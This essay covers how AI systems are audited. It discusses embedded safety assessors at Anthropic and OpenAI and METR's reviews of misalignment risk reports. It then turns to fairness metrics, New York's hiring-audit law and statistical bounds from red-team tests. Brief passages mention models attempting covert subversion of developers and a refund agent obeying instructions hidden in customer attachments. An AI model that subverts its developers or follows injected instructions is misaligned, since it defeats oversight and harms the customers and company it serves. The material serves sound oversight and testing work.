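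Alarms are easier to use because the practitioner can check them another way. If the tool indicates that membership of a women's football club affects the model's output, the practitioner can submit matched CVs with and without the club. The conclusion then rests on that test, and the interpretability result only narrows the search. For most fairness and robustness claims, interpretability results can currently do no more than guide testing. They aren't reliable enough to show that a fault is absent.

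### Assessors inside AI companies

Developers of the most advanced models began admitting outsiders in the autumn of 2026, much as Casper and colleagues had suggested. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of employees. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. He also reports that the company encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

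Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

Redactions can still remove much of the evidence readers need. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader scope than the categories it announced in October, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions on risk and a table of the important evidence it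 could and could not discuss. Readers can see where the gaps are, but they can't check whether the missing evidence supports the conclusions. That check is especially important because METR says much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations.

OpenAI's programme is more restrictive. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, describes its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning and selected internal evaluations. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-like access. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to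 grant it. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff who take part.

Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. The full version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A serious fault in an internal model could therefore appear in the committee's version but not in the public one.

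Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. An attestation resembles the signed statement that ISAE 3000 requires from management, and it makes OpenAI answerable for what an employee said. But the requirement also lets OpenAI keep an awkward account out of the report by declining to attest, if nothing else confirms the account. Apollo Research may at least disclose that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

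Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers agree. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is reasonable for a security hole that attackers could use, but the case for it is weaker when the finding is about a model's general behaviour.

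These arrangements give auditors access, but not always a claim to test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that talk of auditing is premature because AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) tries to address this by building assessments around developers' stated safety claims. Apollo's OpenAI pilot will assess four such claims. One is that models have not attempted subversion, meaning covert work against their developers' intentions, during internal use. A single confirmed attempt would prove that claim false. Another is that "strong" evaluations do not elicit subversion. To test that claim, the parties would first have to agree on what counts as strong.

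### Agreeing with a conclusion but not the evidence

Anthropic did state its claims in its August risk report. The section on misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend, makes eight main claims, including that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this section for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report, before METR had the deeper access. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

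The outside reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Even modest access to internal documents changed how they weighed the evidence, because examples left out of the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

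METR had reached similar verdicts before. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February 2026 edition, it agreed that the risk was very low but found that the report did not adequately support this. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but thought several of the supporting claims were weak. METR had better access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, because Anthropic shared extensive non-public data. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but disagreed with the company about its early warning threshold, which METR thought the models might already have crossed.

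An assurance practitioner cannot give a positive opinion on a well-informed best guess, even though a policymaker can make good use of one. The practitioner would be telling readers that the evidence is sufficient, and here the reviewers found that it was not. The practitioner would have to look for better evidence, perhaps from direct tests of the models' capabilities, and could use it to support the company's conclusion while rejecting its argument. METR does not present all its work as auditing. It said in an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything.

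### Below the threshold

How a practitioner should handle missing evidence depends on how much of the claim it affects and when the problem is discovered. Suppose 1,500 women and 1,500 men apply to the employer each month, and the February log is lost. In the other five months the model passed 36 per cent of men and 32.4 per cent of women, a ratio of 0.90. If men's pass rate was the same in February, the women's rate that month would have had to fall below 10.8 per cent to bring the half-year ratio under 0.80. The practitioner can give a qualified conclusion, stating that the claim is fairly stated except for the possible effects of the missing month.

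Suppose the February log survives, but the vendor ran three versions of the model side by side and no month's log records which version produced each result. The practitioner can't attribute any results to version 4. This gap affects the whole claim, so the practitioner should issue a disclaimer, a report stating that the practitioner cannot reach a conclusion. If the employer says in advance that it will not release the log, the practitioner should decline the engagement unless the law requires it to proceed.

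Critics can object that strict thresholds reward bad record-keeping. A vendor that keeps careful logs might receive an adverse conclusion because they show a ratio of 0.76, while a competitor that logs nothing has no finding against it. Where audits are voluntary, vendors might even start keeping fewer records.

Defenders of strict thresholds can reply that a refusal is informative, which is a good reply when the refusal is public. A recruitment agency that reads "we could not trace this vendor's decisions to a version of its model" has learned something important about the vendor. A disclaimer produces a report, although the client may not circulate it. When a practitioner declines the engagement, outsiders usually learn nothing, because practitioners owe their clients confidentiality, and the vendor can quietly approach another firm.

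Transluce has committed to publishing what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. An assurance standard could require the same of every practitioner. The life-cycle framework by Kim and colleagues goes further by giving inadequate access its lowest rating, so a team that withholds its records gets a bad result instead of no result.

An unfavourable conclusion can also be reached with less evidence. If the five months with surviving records had shown a ratio of 0.60, women would have needed a pass rate of about 65 per cent in February, 1.8 times the men's rate, to raise the half-year ratio to 0.80. Without some sign that February was that unusual, the practitioner could reasonably report a breach. ISAE 3000 requires practitioners who qualify a conclusion over missing evidence to describe any material misstatement they know about. Where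 a vendor has kept no logs, researchers who can submit applications can send it matched CVs and publish the difference in scores.

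## Evidence that a system is fair

Even with complete logs and full access to a model, a practitioner has to choose among the many fairness metrics researchers have proposed, and that choice can reverse an audit's conclusion. This is clearer in lending than in hiring, because a loan has a definite outcome, which is whether the borrower repays it.

### Three measures of one model

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for a loan, and 600 people in group A and 400 in group B would repay it. In both groups, the lender's model approves 80 per cent of the people who would repay and 20 per cent of those who would not. It approves 560 people from group A, of whom 480 would repay, and 440 from group B, of whom 320 would.

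| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Approved ÷ all applicants | 560 ÷ 1,000 = 56% | 440 ÷ 1,000 = 44% |
| False rejection rate | Rejected repayers ÷ all repayers | 120 ÷ 600 = 20% | 80 ÷ 400 = 20% |
| False approval rate | Approved non-repayers ÷ all non-repayers | 80 ÷ 400 = 20% | 120 ÷ 600 = 20% |
| Predictive value | Approved repayers ÷ all approved | 480 ÷ 560 = 86% | 320 ÷ 440 = 73% |

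The selection-rate ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the other's, here 44 ÷ 56, or 0.79. That fails the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment practice that treats a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. The false rejection rate and the false approval rate are both 20 per cent in each group, so the model has equal error rates. Its predictive value is unequal, because 86 per cent of the people it approves in group A would repay, compared with 73 per cent in group B.

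A practitioner could give three accurate reports on these 2,000 decisions, one favourable and two unfavourable. The measures also matter to different people. Equal error rates matter most to applicants who would repay, because they then have the same chance of a loan in either group. Equal predictive value matters to the lender and to anyone who treats an approval as a sign of creditworthiness. The selection-rate ratio shows how the lender divides its loans between the groups, regardless of who would repay.

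### Why the measures conflict

The lender might try to fix the model by changing the score group B needs for approval. With group A unchanged, the results might look like this.

| Cut-off for group B | Approved | Selection-rate ratio | Repayers rejected | Non-repayers approved | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 560 | 1.00 | 10% | 33% | 64% |
| Unchanged | 440 | 0.79 | 20% | 20% | 73% |
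| Higher | 280 | 0.50 | 40% | 7% | 86% |

The lower cut-off equalises selection rates and the higher one equalises predictive value, but each moves the other two measures further from equality. A US employer could not make either change to a hiring test, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits different cut-off scores by race or sex.

Better engineering would not remove the conflict unless it removed the model's mistakes. In *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that one equation links the measures for any yes-or-no decision. If p is the share of a group who would repay and V is the predictive value, then:

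false approval rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × (1 − false rejection rate)

For group A, p/(1 − p) is 1.5, and for group B it is 0.67. If both groups have the same predictive value and the same false rejection rate, their false approval rates must differ. For example, if both have a predictive value of 86 per cent and a false rejection rate of 20 per cent, the false approval rate is about 20 per cent for group A and about 9 per cent for group B.

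The conflict arises only when the groups' repayment rates differ and the model makes mistakes. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They required a given score to mean the same probability in every group, and people with the same outcome to have the same average score in every group. Both conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups' underlying rates are equal. The selection-rate ratio adds another conflict. When repayment rates differ, a model with equal error rates can approve equal shares of each group only if it approves repayers and non-repayers equally often, which would make it useless.

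This research followed a public dispute about COMPAS, a program that US courts used to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. The program's developer replied that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups. Both statements could be true because the two groups had different recorded reoffending rates.

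The theorem doesn't settle which measure to use, because that depends partly on why the underlying rates differ, which can't be determined from a decision log. If group B defaults more often because earlier lenders charged its members higher interest, a lender who insists on equal predictive value will prolong the disadvantage. But if the difference reflects what applicants can now afford, a lower cut-off will give more of them loans they can't repay.

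The available records also limit the choice. A real lender learns only whether the people it approves repay, so it can calculate the predictive values of 86 and 73 per cent. But it never learns which people the model wrongly rejected, 120 in group A and 80 in group B, so it can't calculate either error rate. It could estimate the rates by approving a random sample of the people its model rejects and waiting to see who repays, but few lenders would welcome the cost. An employer has the same difficulty with applicants it never hired. Selection rates are much easier to audit because they need only the decisions and the group labels.

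### Who can choose the measure

A useful standard has to specify the measure, the groups to compare, the outcome that counts and the tolerance. If the client could pick any one of the three measures, many models would pass on at least one, but if all three were required, almost any imperfect model whose groups differ would fail.

A standards committee can write the formulas for measuring fairness, but it has no special claim to decide who should bear a model's mistakes. Legislatures have the best claim to decide that, and regulators can do so where a legislature has given them the power.

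In the United States that power is narrow. The four-fifths rule, the best-known number in fairness auditing, comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies issued in 1978. It was never a binding limit, because the main federal law on employment discrimination lets the EEOC issue binding regulations only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting, as the agency states in its 2026 regulatory plan.

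On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind the selection standards in the Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. Employers are still liable for disparate impact, meaning practices that disadvantage a group without an adequate business reason. National Law Review reported that the commission had said earlier that rescission would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines.

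The IAASB allows assurance practitioners to presume that established criteria are suitable. The vote weakens the case for treating 0.80 as an established criterion. Practitioners can still use the figure, but they may now have to explain why it suits the engagement.

### How many people a ratio needs

Even with an agreed tolerance, checking whether a system meets it requires data on enough people. Suppose a hiring model selects 300 of 1,000 applicants in one group and 25 of 100 in another. The selection rates are 30 and 25 per cent, a ratio of 0.83. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is √[(1 − 0.30)/300 + (1 − 0.25)/25], or 0.18, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of about 0.59 to 1.19.

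Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the smaller group. Adding a million applicants to the larger group would narrow the interval only to about 0.59 to 1.17. For a one-sided 95 per cent lower bound to exceed 0.80, the smaller group would need about 5,250 people and the larger one 52,500, if the rates and the groups' proportions stayed the same. A one-sided bound allows a 5 per cent risk of overstating the ratio. The stricter rule applied to the hiring model earlier, which uses the lower end of the two-sided interval, would require about 7,450 people in the smaller group.

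Even with a sample of 5,250, the employer has about a 50 per cent chance of passing if the true ratio is 0.83, because about half of all such samples will give a lower figure. To raise that chance to 80 per cent, the employer would need about 12,000 people in the smaller group.

A standard must also decide whether statistical uncertainty counts for or against the employer. Many analysts test whether the difference between two selection rates is statistically significant, meaning too large to be easily explained by chance. If the model had selected 22 of the 100 people in the smaller group, the ratio would be 0.73, but the difference would not be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Small samples therefore favour the employer under this test, but count against it under a rule that the ratio's lower bound must exceed 0.80.

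The lower-bound rule is the right one for a positive opinion, because the employer is asking others to rely on its claim. But few employers receive 5,250 applications from a small minority, so most could not get that opinion for every group. They could still publish the ratio with its interval and make no claim about the tolerance. Some guidance avoids the problem by not setting a fixed sample size. Brackmann's *Keeping AI in Check* proposes a process for continuous ethical audits in which the sample size varies with the context.

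### New York City's fixed test

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* is the main trial of a fixed fairness test. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls it the most developed audit mandate. Employers may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

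The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which has enforced the law since July 2023, set out the calculation in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). For a tool that selects people, the auditor divides each category's selection rate by the highest category's rate to get an "impact ratio". For a tool that scores people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the median for the whole sample. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

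New York's Local Law 144 prescribes how to calculate the ratio but sets no minimum. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.50 may keep using it under this law, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The department's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law requires no specific action in response to an audit's results.

Comparing the shares of women and men who score above the median can mislead. Suppose 500 of 1,000 women and 500 of 1,000 men score above it, a ratio of 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 200 scorers, and 60 of them are women, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 0.43. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) criticises the use of the median for this reason, since employers set their own cut-offs.

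Auditors also had to fill gaps in the rules. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules let the auditor or a standards body decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, whose authors include Brown and others at an audit firm, sets out 14 criteria they derived from the law's text and their own experience of testing. Eight concern the disparate impact analysis, such as how to define the tool, the dataset and the favourable outcome. Three concern governance and three concern risk assessment, neither of which the law explicitly requires.

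Under this framework, the employer runs the tests and the auditor checks them. The auditor assesses the employer's reasons for each important choice, such as whether to count interviews or job offers as selection. This is a sensible way to expose choices that a ratio alone would hide. But another auditor could accept different reasons, and none of the 14 criteria sets a minimum ratio. One criterion requires significance calculations that satisfy the Uniform Guidelines, so the EEOC's vote weakens that criterion too.

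### What employers published

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers in the months after enforcement began. They found 18 audit reports (about 5 per cent of the sample) and 13 notices to candidates (about 3 per cent).

The 95 per cent did not necessarily break the law, because the rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same model and only one might need an audit. Since employers decide for themselves whether the rules apply, an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

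Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty at $547,500 a year, but a published low ratio could help someone bring a much larger discrimination claim. Nearly all the ratios in the reports the researchers found exceeded 0.80. Employers with worse figures may have withheld their audits or stopped using their tools, so the published ratios are poor evidence about hiring tools in general.

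By November 2024 Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. Because the law fixes the formula, the audits could be combined in one dataset, an advantage over criteria written for each engagement. But auditors did not apply even this formula consistently. An impact ratio should never exceed 1, because the denominator is always the rate for the most selected group, yet 54 per cent of the audits contained at least one that did. This happened because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the benchmark.

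The data were often a bigger problem than the calculations. Under the rules, auditors should use historical data from real applicants, but may use test data if there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit. DCWP has set no requirement for statistical significance or for test data. Gerchick and colleagues found that some auditors had used a random number generator to make up applicants' scores, so those audits provided no evidence about the tools. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, and readers often could not tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the report.

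Enforcement did little to correct this. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent never reached the department.

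The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff, a new analytics division and a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement. Better enforcement could increase the number of audits and catch obvious errors, but the city would still have to set a minimum ratio and write a rule for sample size.

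Some critics reject the ratio altogether. One commenter on the draft rules argued that fairness is more than an impact ratio, and that an audit must also consider whether the scores are valid, meaning they measure what the job needs (DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*). This is a good reason not to call the result a finding of fairness, but a weaker reason not to measure selection rates, which can reveal a disparity that a validity study might then explain.

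### Missing and inferred group labels

Applicants often decline to state their race or sex. In Gerchick and colleagues' sample, 83 per cent of audits lacked this information for some applicants, and in several audits those applicants far outnumbered the rest. New York requires auditors to report how many applicants lack this information but leaves them out of the ratios.

An auditor can calculate how much the missing labels could change the ratio between women's and men's selection rates. Suppose a tool selects 144 of 400 known women (36 per cent) and 40 per cent of known men, a ratio of 0.90. Another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If all 100 were rejected women, the women's rate would be 144 ÷ 500, or 28.8 per cent, and the ratio would fall to 0.72. If all 100 were selected women, the ratio would rise to 1.22. Both calculations keep the men's rate at 40 per cent.

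The decision log can narrow the range. If it shows that the tool selected 38 of the 100, the lowest ratio comes from assuming that only the 62 rejected applicants were women. The range is then 0.78 to 1.04. Gerchick and colleagues recommend analysing the unlabelled applicants' results for this purpose. They did not use those results in their calculations, which showed that 70 per cent of the published ratios could have been below 0.80 in the worst case. The figure was 28 per cent when they assumed that the unlabelled applicants had a similar mix of groups to the labelled ones.

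Another option is to infer the labels, for example by guessing sex from first names or race from surnames and addresses. Errors in the guesses usually make groups look more alike. Suppose a tool considers equal numbers of women and men and selects 27 per cent of the women and 36 per cent of the men, a ratio of 0.75. If a program mislabels 15 per cent of each group at random, the selection rates will appear to be 28.35 per cent for women and 34.65 per cent for men. The ratio will then appear to be 0.82, and a tool that fails the test will seem to pass it. If the program's error rate is known and the errors are random, a statistician can correct for them, but names may be harder to classify in some communities than in others.

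New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) prohibits inferred demographic labels in its bias audits. This keeps a biased system from passing because its labels were inferred wrongly, but auditors must then rely on what applicants choose to disclose. A standard could allow inferred labels as supporting evidence if the auditor tests them against people who stated their group and reports the error rates.

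Law also affects what data employers can collect. The EU AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data such as ethnic origin where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. In the United States, the EEOC voted on 8 December to scrap a 60-year-old rule requiring tens of thousands of companies to submit a report on staff demographics, according to the Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026). New York's rule takes its race and sex categories from the EEOC report, so the city may have to define its own.

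### Small and overlapping groups

A tool can treat women and black applicants well on average and still treat black women badly, which is why New York requires combined categories. But combining categories leaves fewer people in each group, so one decision can change the result considerably. In one of DCWP's examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for an impact ratio of 0.79, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

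The rules let auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. This is a poor safeguard against imprecise estimates because it depends on a group's share of the data, not its size. DCWP's other example has 168 applicants, so a group of four exceeds 2 per cent and must be included. Three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men score above the median, and this rate, tied with that of Hispanic men, becomes the benchmark for every other group. In a dataset of a million applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 19,000, even though it is large enough for a precise estimate.

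Testing many groups also produces false alarms. The rule's example of a selection tool has 23 categories, three of which are benchmarks, leaving 20 comparisons. If each comparison independently had a 5 per cent chance of falling below 0.80 by luck, a tool that treated everyone evenly would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one low ratio. This may partly explain why 53 per cent of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected had at least one ratio below 0.80, although their data cannot separate luck from real disparities.

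A standard could set a minimum number of people for each published ratio and require an uncertainty interval beside it. It could also specify how auditors should adjust for the number of comparisons. For groups below the minimum, the auditor could combine several years' data or examine individual cases, and the report should state that the evidence does not support a conclusion about them.

### Systems that produce text

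When a language model scores or shortlists applicants, an auditor can compare selection rates as with any other model. The matched CVs described earlier, identical except for the name, add evidence that ordinary records can't provide. Economists developed this method to test human recruiters. Bertrand and Mullainathan found in 2004 that CVs with names common among white Americans got about 50 per cent more calls from employers than identical ones with names common among black Americans.

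Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 CVs to a model twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. The model passes 360 with the man's name and 342 with the woman's, including 40 that pass only with the man's name and 22 that pass only with the woman's. The gap is 1.8 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.3 to 3.3, which is good evidence that names affect the outcome. Comparing 1,000 real women with 1,000 real men at the same pass rates would give an interval from −2.4 to 6.0 points, too wide to detect the effect. Since a language model may answer differently each time, the auditor should also submit some CVs several times under the same name to measure how much the results vary when the name doesn't change.

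The matched test is precise because it is narrow. It can support a claim that names don't affect the score, but not a claim about selection rates. A model that ignores names but marks applicants down for career breaks could pass far fewer women than men, and changing the name would not reveal that difference.

Free text has no selection rate, so if an assistant writes a summary of each candidate for a recruiter, the auditor first has to define what would make the summaries unfair, such as leaving out qualifications or describing equal experience less favourably. Ready-made benchmarks rarely fit such a task. BBQ, which Parrish and colleagues published in 2022, includes questions about people in short scenes that don't give enough information for an answer. A model shows bias if it picks the person who fits a stereotype instead of answering that it can't tell. A good score is useful evidence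 about how the model handles stereotypes in such questions, but weak evidence that its candidate summaries are fair.

Auditors also increasingly need another language model to grade the text at scale. Suppose 1 per cent of summaries of women and 1 per cent of summaries of men belittle the candidate. A grading model flags all of these, but also wrongly flags 3 per cent of the harmless summaries of women and 1 per cent of those of men. The auditor will report rates of about 4 per cent for women and 2 per cent for men, a gap that comes entirely from the grader's errors. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), a study of how users' names affect ChatGPT's responses, found that its grading model agreed with human raters less often about race than about gender. People therefore need to check a random sample of both flagged and unflagged text for each group.

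### The ISO and European bias standards

ISO/IEC TS 12791, a technical specification from 2024, explains how to treat unwanted bias in machine learning systems that sort cases into categories or predict numbers. It applies to the lending model but was not written for free text. It addresses bias throughout a system's life, from identifying the people the system may affect to selecting data and testing the results. It describes techniques such as giving under-represented groups more weight in training, but it sets no maximum difference between groups.

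The draft European standard prEN 18283 covers concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems. It is one of the standards meant to support the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to address them. A single fairness ratio is unlikely to suit all of the Act's high-risk uses, which range from hiring and credit to border control.

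Common definitions would still help practitioners. Article 9 already requires each provider to define its metrics and thresholds before testing. If the final standard also requires the provider to explain each choice, practitioners can assess the reasons. Two providers could still use the same formula with different tolerances, and both could comply. A regulator for credit or employment could prevent this by setting the tolerance for its field, if the law gives it that power.

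## Evidence that a system is robust

A robustness claim is about how a system behaves when conditions change, for example in fog or when a customer tries to deceive it. Practitioners usually have to create such conditions, or collect examples of them, to test the system, whereas a fairness audit can often measure decisions the system has already made.

### Writing the claim

Nobody can test the claim "the system is robust" because it doesn't specify a behaviour, the conditions or an acceptance level. The table gives all three for an image classifier in a car and a language-model agent that handles refunds.

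| Part of the claim | Road-sign classifier | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| System | Version 3, with the car's front camera | Version 7, with its current instructions and payment tools |
| Behaviour | Identifies the sign correctly | Follows the company's refund policy |
| Conditions | Daylight photographs with random noise up to level 3 on a published five-level scale | Customers' requests in English, including misspellings and irrelevant attachments |
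| Acceptance level | At least 95 per cent correct | Fewer than 1 breach per 1,000 requests |

A practitioner could test either claim and find it false, but both leave gaps. Suppose the classifier identifies 9,700 of 10,000 signs in clear photographs, including 490 of the 500 stop signs. With noise it identifies 9,560, including only 350 stop signs. It still meets the 95 per cent level but misses 30 per cent of stop signs. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness standards for the EU AI Act, distinguishes "robustness of what" from "robustness to what". The claim defines the noise precisely but the required behaviour too loosely, and a separate acceptance level for stop signs would fix this.

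### One kind of change and another

Robustness is specific to the condition tested, as Owotogbe and colleagues put it, so evidence that a classifier tolerates noise is only weak evidence that it tolerates fog. Noise alters each pixel separately, and a classifier trained on noisy photographs may learn to average it out. Averaging helps little when fog lowers the contrast of the whole sign. The refund agent may likewise cope with many misspellings and still obey an instruction that a customer has hidden in an attachment.

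A draft standard that ISO (2025) circulated for comment separates conditions inside a system's intended domain from those outside it. For software designed to recognise the German spoken in Germany, background chatter and rare technical words are inside the domain, and Austrian German is outside it. A developer may want to test both, but good results with background chatter don't show that the software can recognise Austrian German.

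Even a change in the mix of ordinary inputs can change a system's overall accuracy. Suppose speech-recognition software recognises 95 per cent of women's sentences and 85 per cent of men's. Its overall accuracy will be 90 per cent if half the speakers are men and 87 per cent if four-fifths are, although its accuracy for each group is the same in both cases.

### Passing every test

Some acceptance levels are so strict that a test may find no failures at all. Suppose the refund agent handles n test requests without a breach. If its true breach rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

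upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The table shows how many tests this takes, and how long a person would need to check the results at two minutes each.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Checking time |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 1 in 100 | 10 hours |
| 2,995 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 hours |
| 29,956 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 hours |
| About 3 million | 1 in a million | 100,000 hours |

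In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applied this arithmetic to eight widely used sets of test prompts for AI safety. The largest has 2,100 prompts, so a perfect result on it shows only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 700. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would pass all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests, 59 per cent of the time. Such tests are still useful for common kinds of failure, because seven of the eight sets have the 299 prompts needed to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 100.

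Under this rule, an agent can meet the claimed breach rate and still fail the test. An agent with a breach rate of 1 in 2,000, half the claimed limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 tests without a breach. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is still only 74 per cent. Developers can improve their chances by planning a larger test that allows some breaches. For example, at most one breach in about 4,740 tests also supports a rate below 1 in 1,000.

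The developer has to choose that plan before testing starts. If it plans 2,995 tests but extends the test to 4,740 after seeing one failure, it gives the agent two chances to pass. For an agent with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, this raises the probability of passing from 5 to nearly 8 per cent. If the developer repairs the agent after the failure, it has to restart the count because the earlier passes belong to a different version.

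Kaur also suggests a way to decide how much evidence to require. Suppose a regulator thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or half that, and that releasing the worse model would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying the better one. By Kaur's calculation, the regulator should require 9,204 tests without a failure. If the two rates were 1 in 100 and half that, 915 would be enough. A standard could require this method, which turns a judgment about how bad each mistake is into a sample size. But someone still has to make that judgment and set the starting odds, and a developer and a regulator are unlikely to agree on them.

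### What the bound assumes

The formula holds only if the tests resemble real use, each test is independent of the others, the system stays the same throughout, and whoever checks the results notices every failure.

The assumption that the tests resemble real use is often the weakest of these. Suppose the agent breaks the refund policy whenever a customer pastes in a forwarded email, and 5 per cent of real customers do this. If none of the 2,995 test requests contains such an email, the agent can pass them all. The calculated upper bound on the failure rate will then be 1 in 1,000, although the true rate is 1 in 20. Passing more tests of the same kind would move the bound even further below the true rate.

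Kaur compared two test sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real questions people had asked chatbots. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions, by two measures of textual similarity. This shows that the sets do not represent ordinary use. They may still represent deliberate attacks, as intended, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

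A company whose agent is already in service can do better by drawing test requests at random from its own logs, as long as the logs cover the customers and period in the claim. A company launching a new agent has no such logs and may have to run a supervised pilot first.

Missed failures weaken the bound. If a grader detects only half of all breaches, 2,995 apparent passes support an upper bound on the breach rate of 1 in 500, not 1 in 1,000. Practitioners can estimate the share it detects by mixing known breaches into the material it grades.

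### Repeated runs of the same prompt

Suppose the company runs 300 refund requests ten times each and reports 3,000 tests. As with the hiring model, repeated runs of one input give largely overlapping information, so the 3,000 tests provide less evidence than 3,000 different requests would.

Statisticians measure this overlap with the intra-cluster correlation. It is 0 if runs of one prompt are no more alike than runs of different prompts, and 1 if runs of one prompt always agree. The design effect then shows how much the overlap increases the variance of the result. With a correlation of 0.5:

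design effect = 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5

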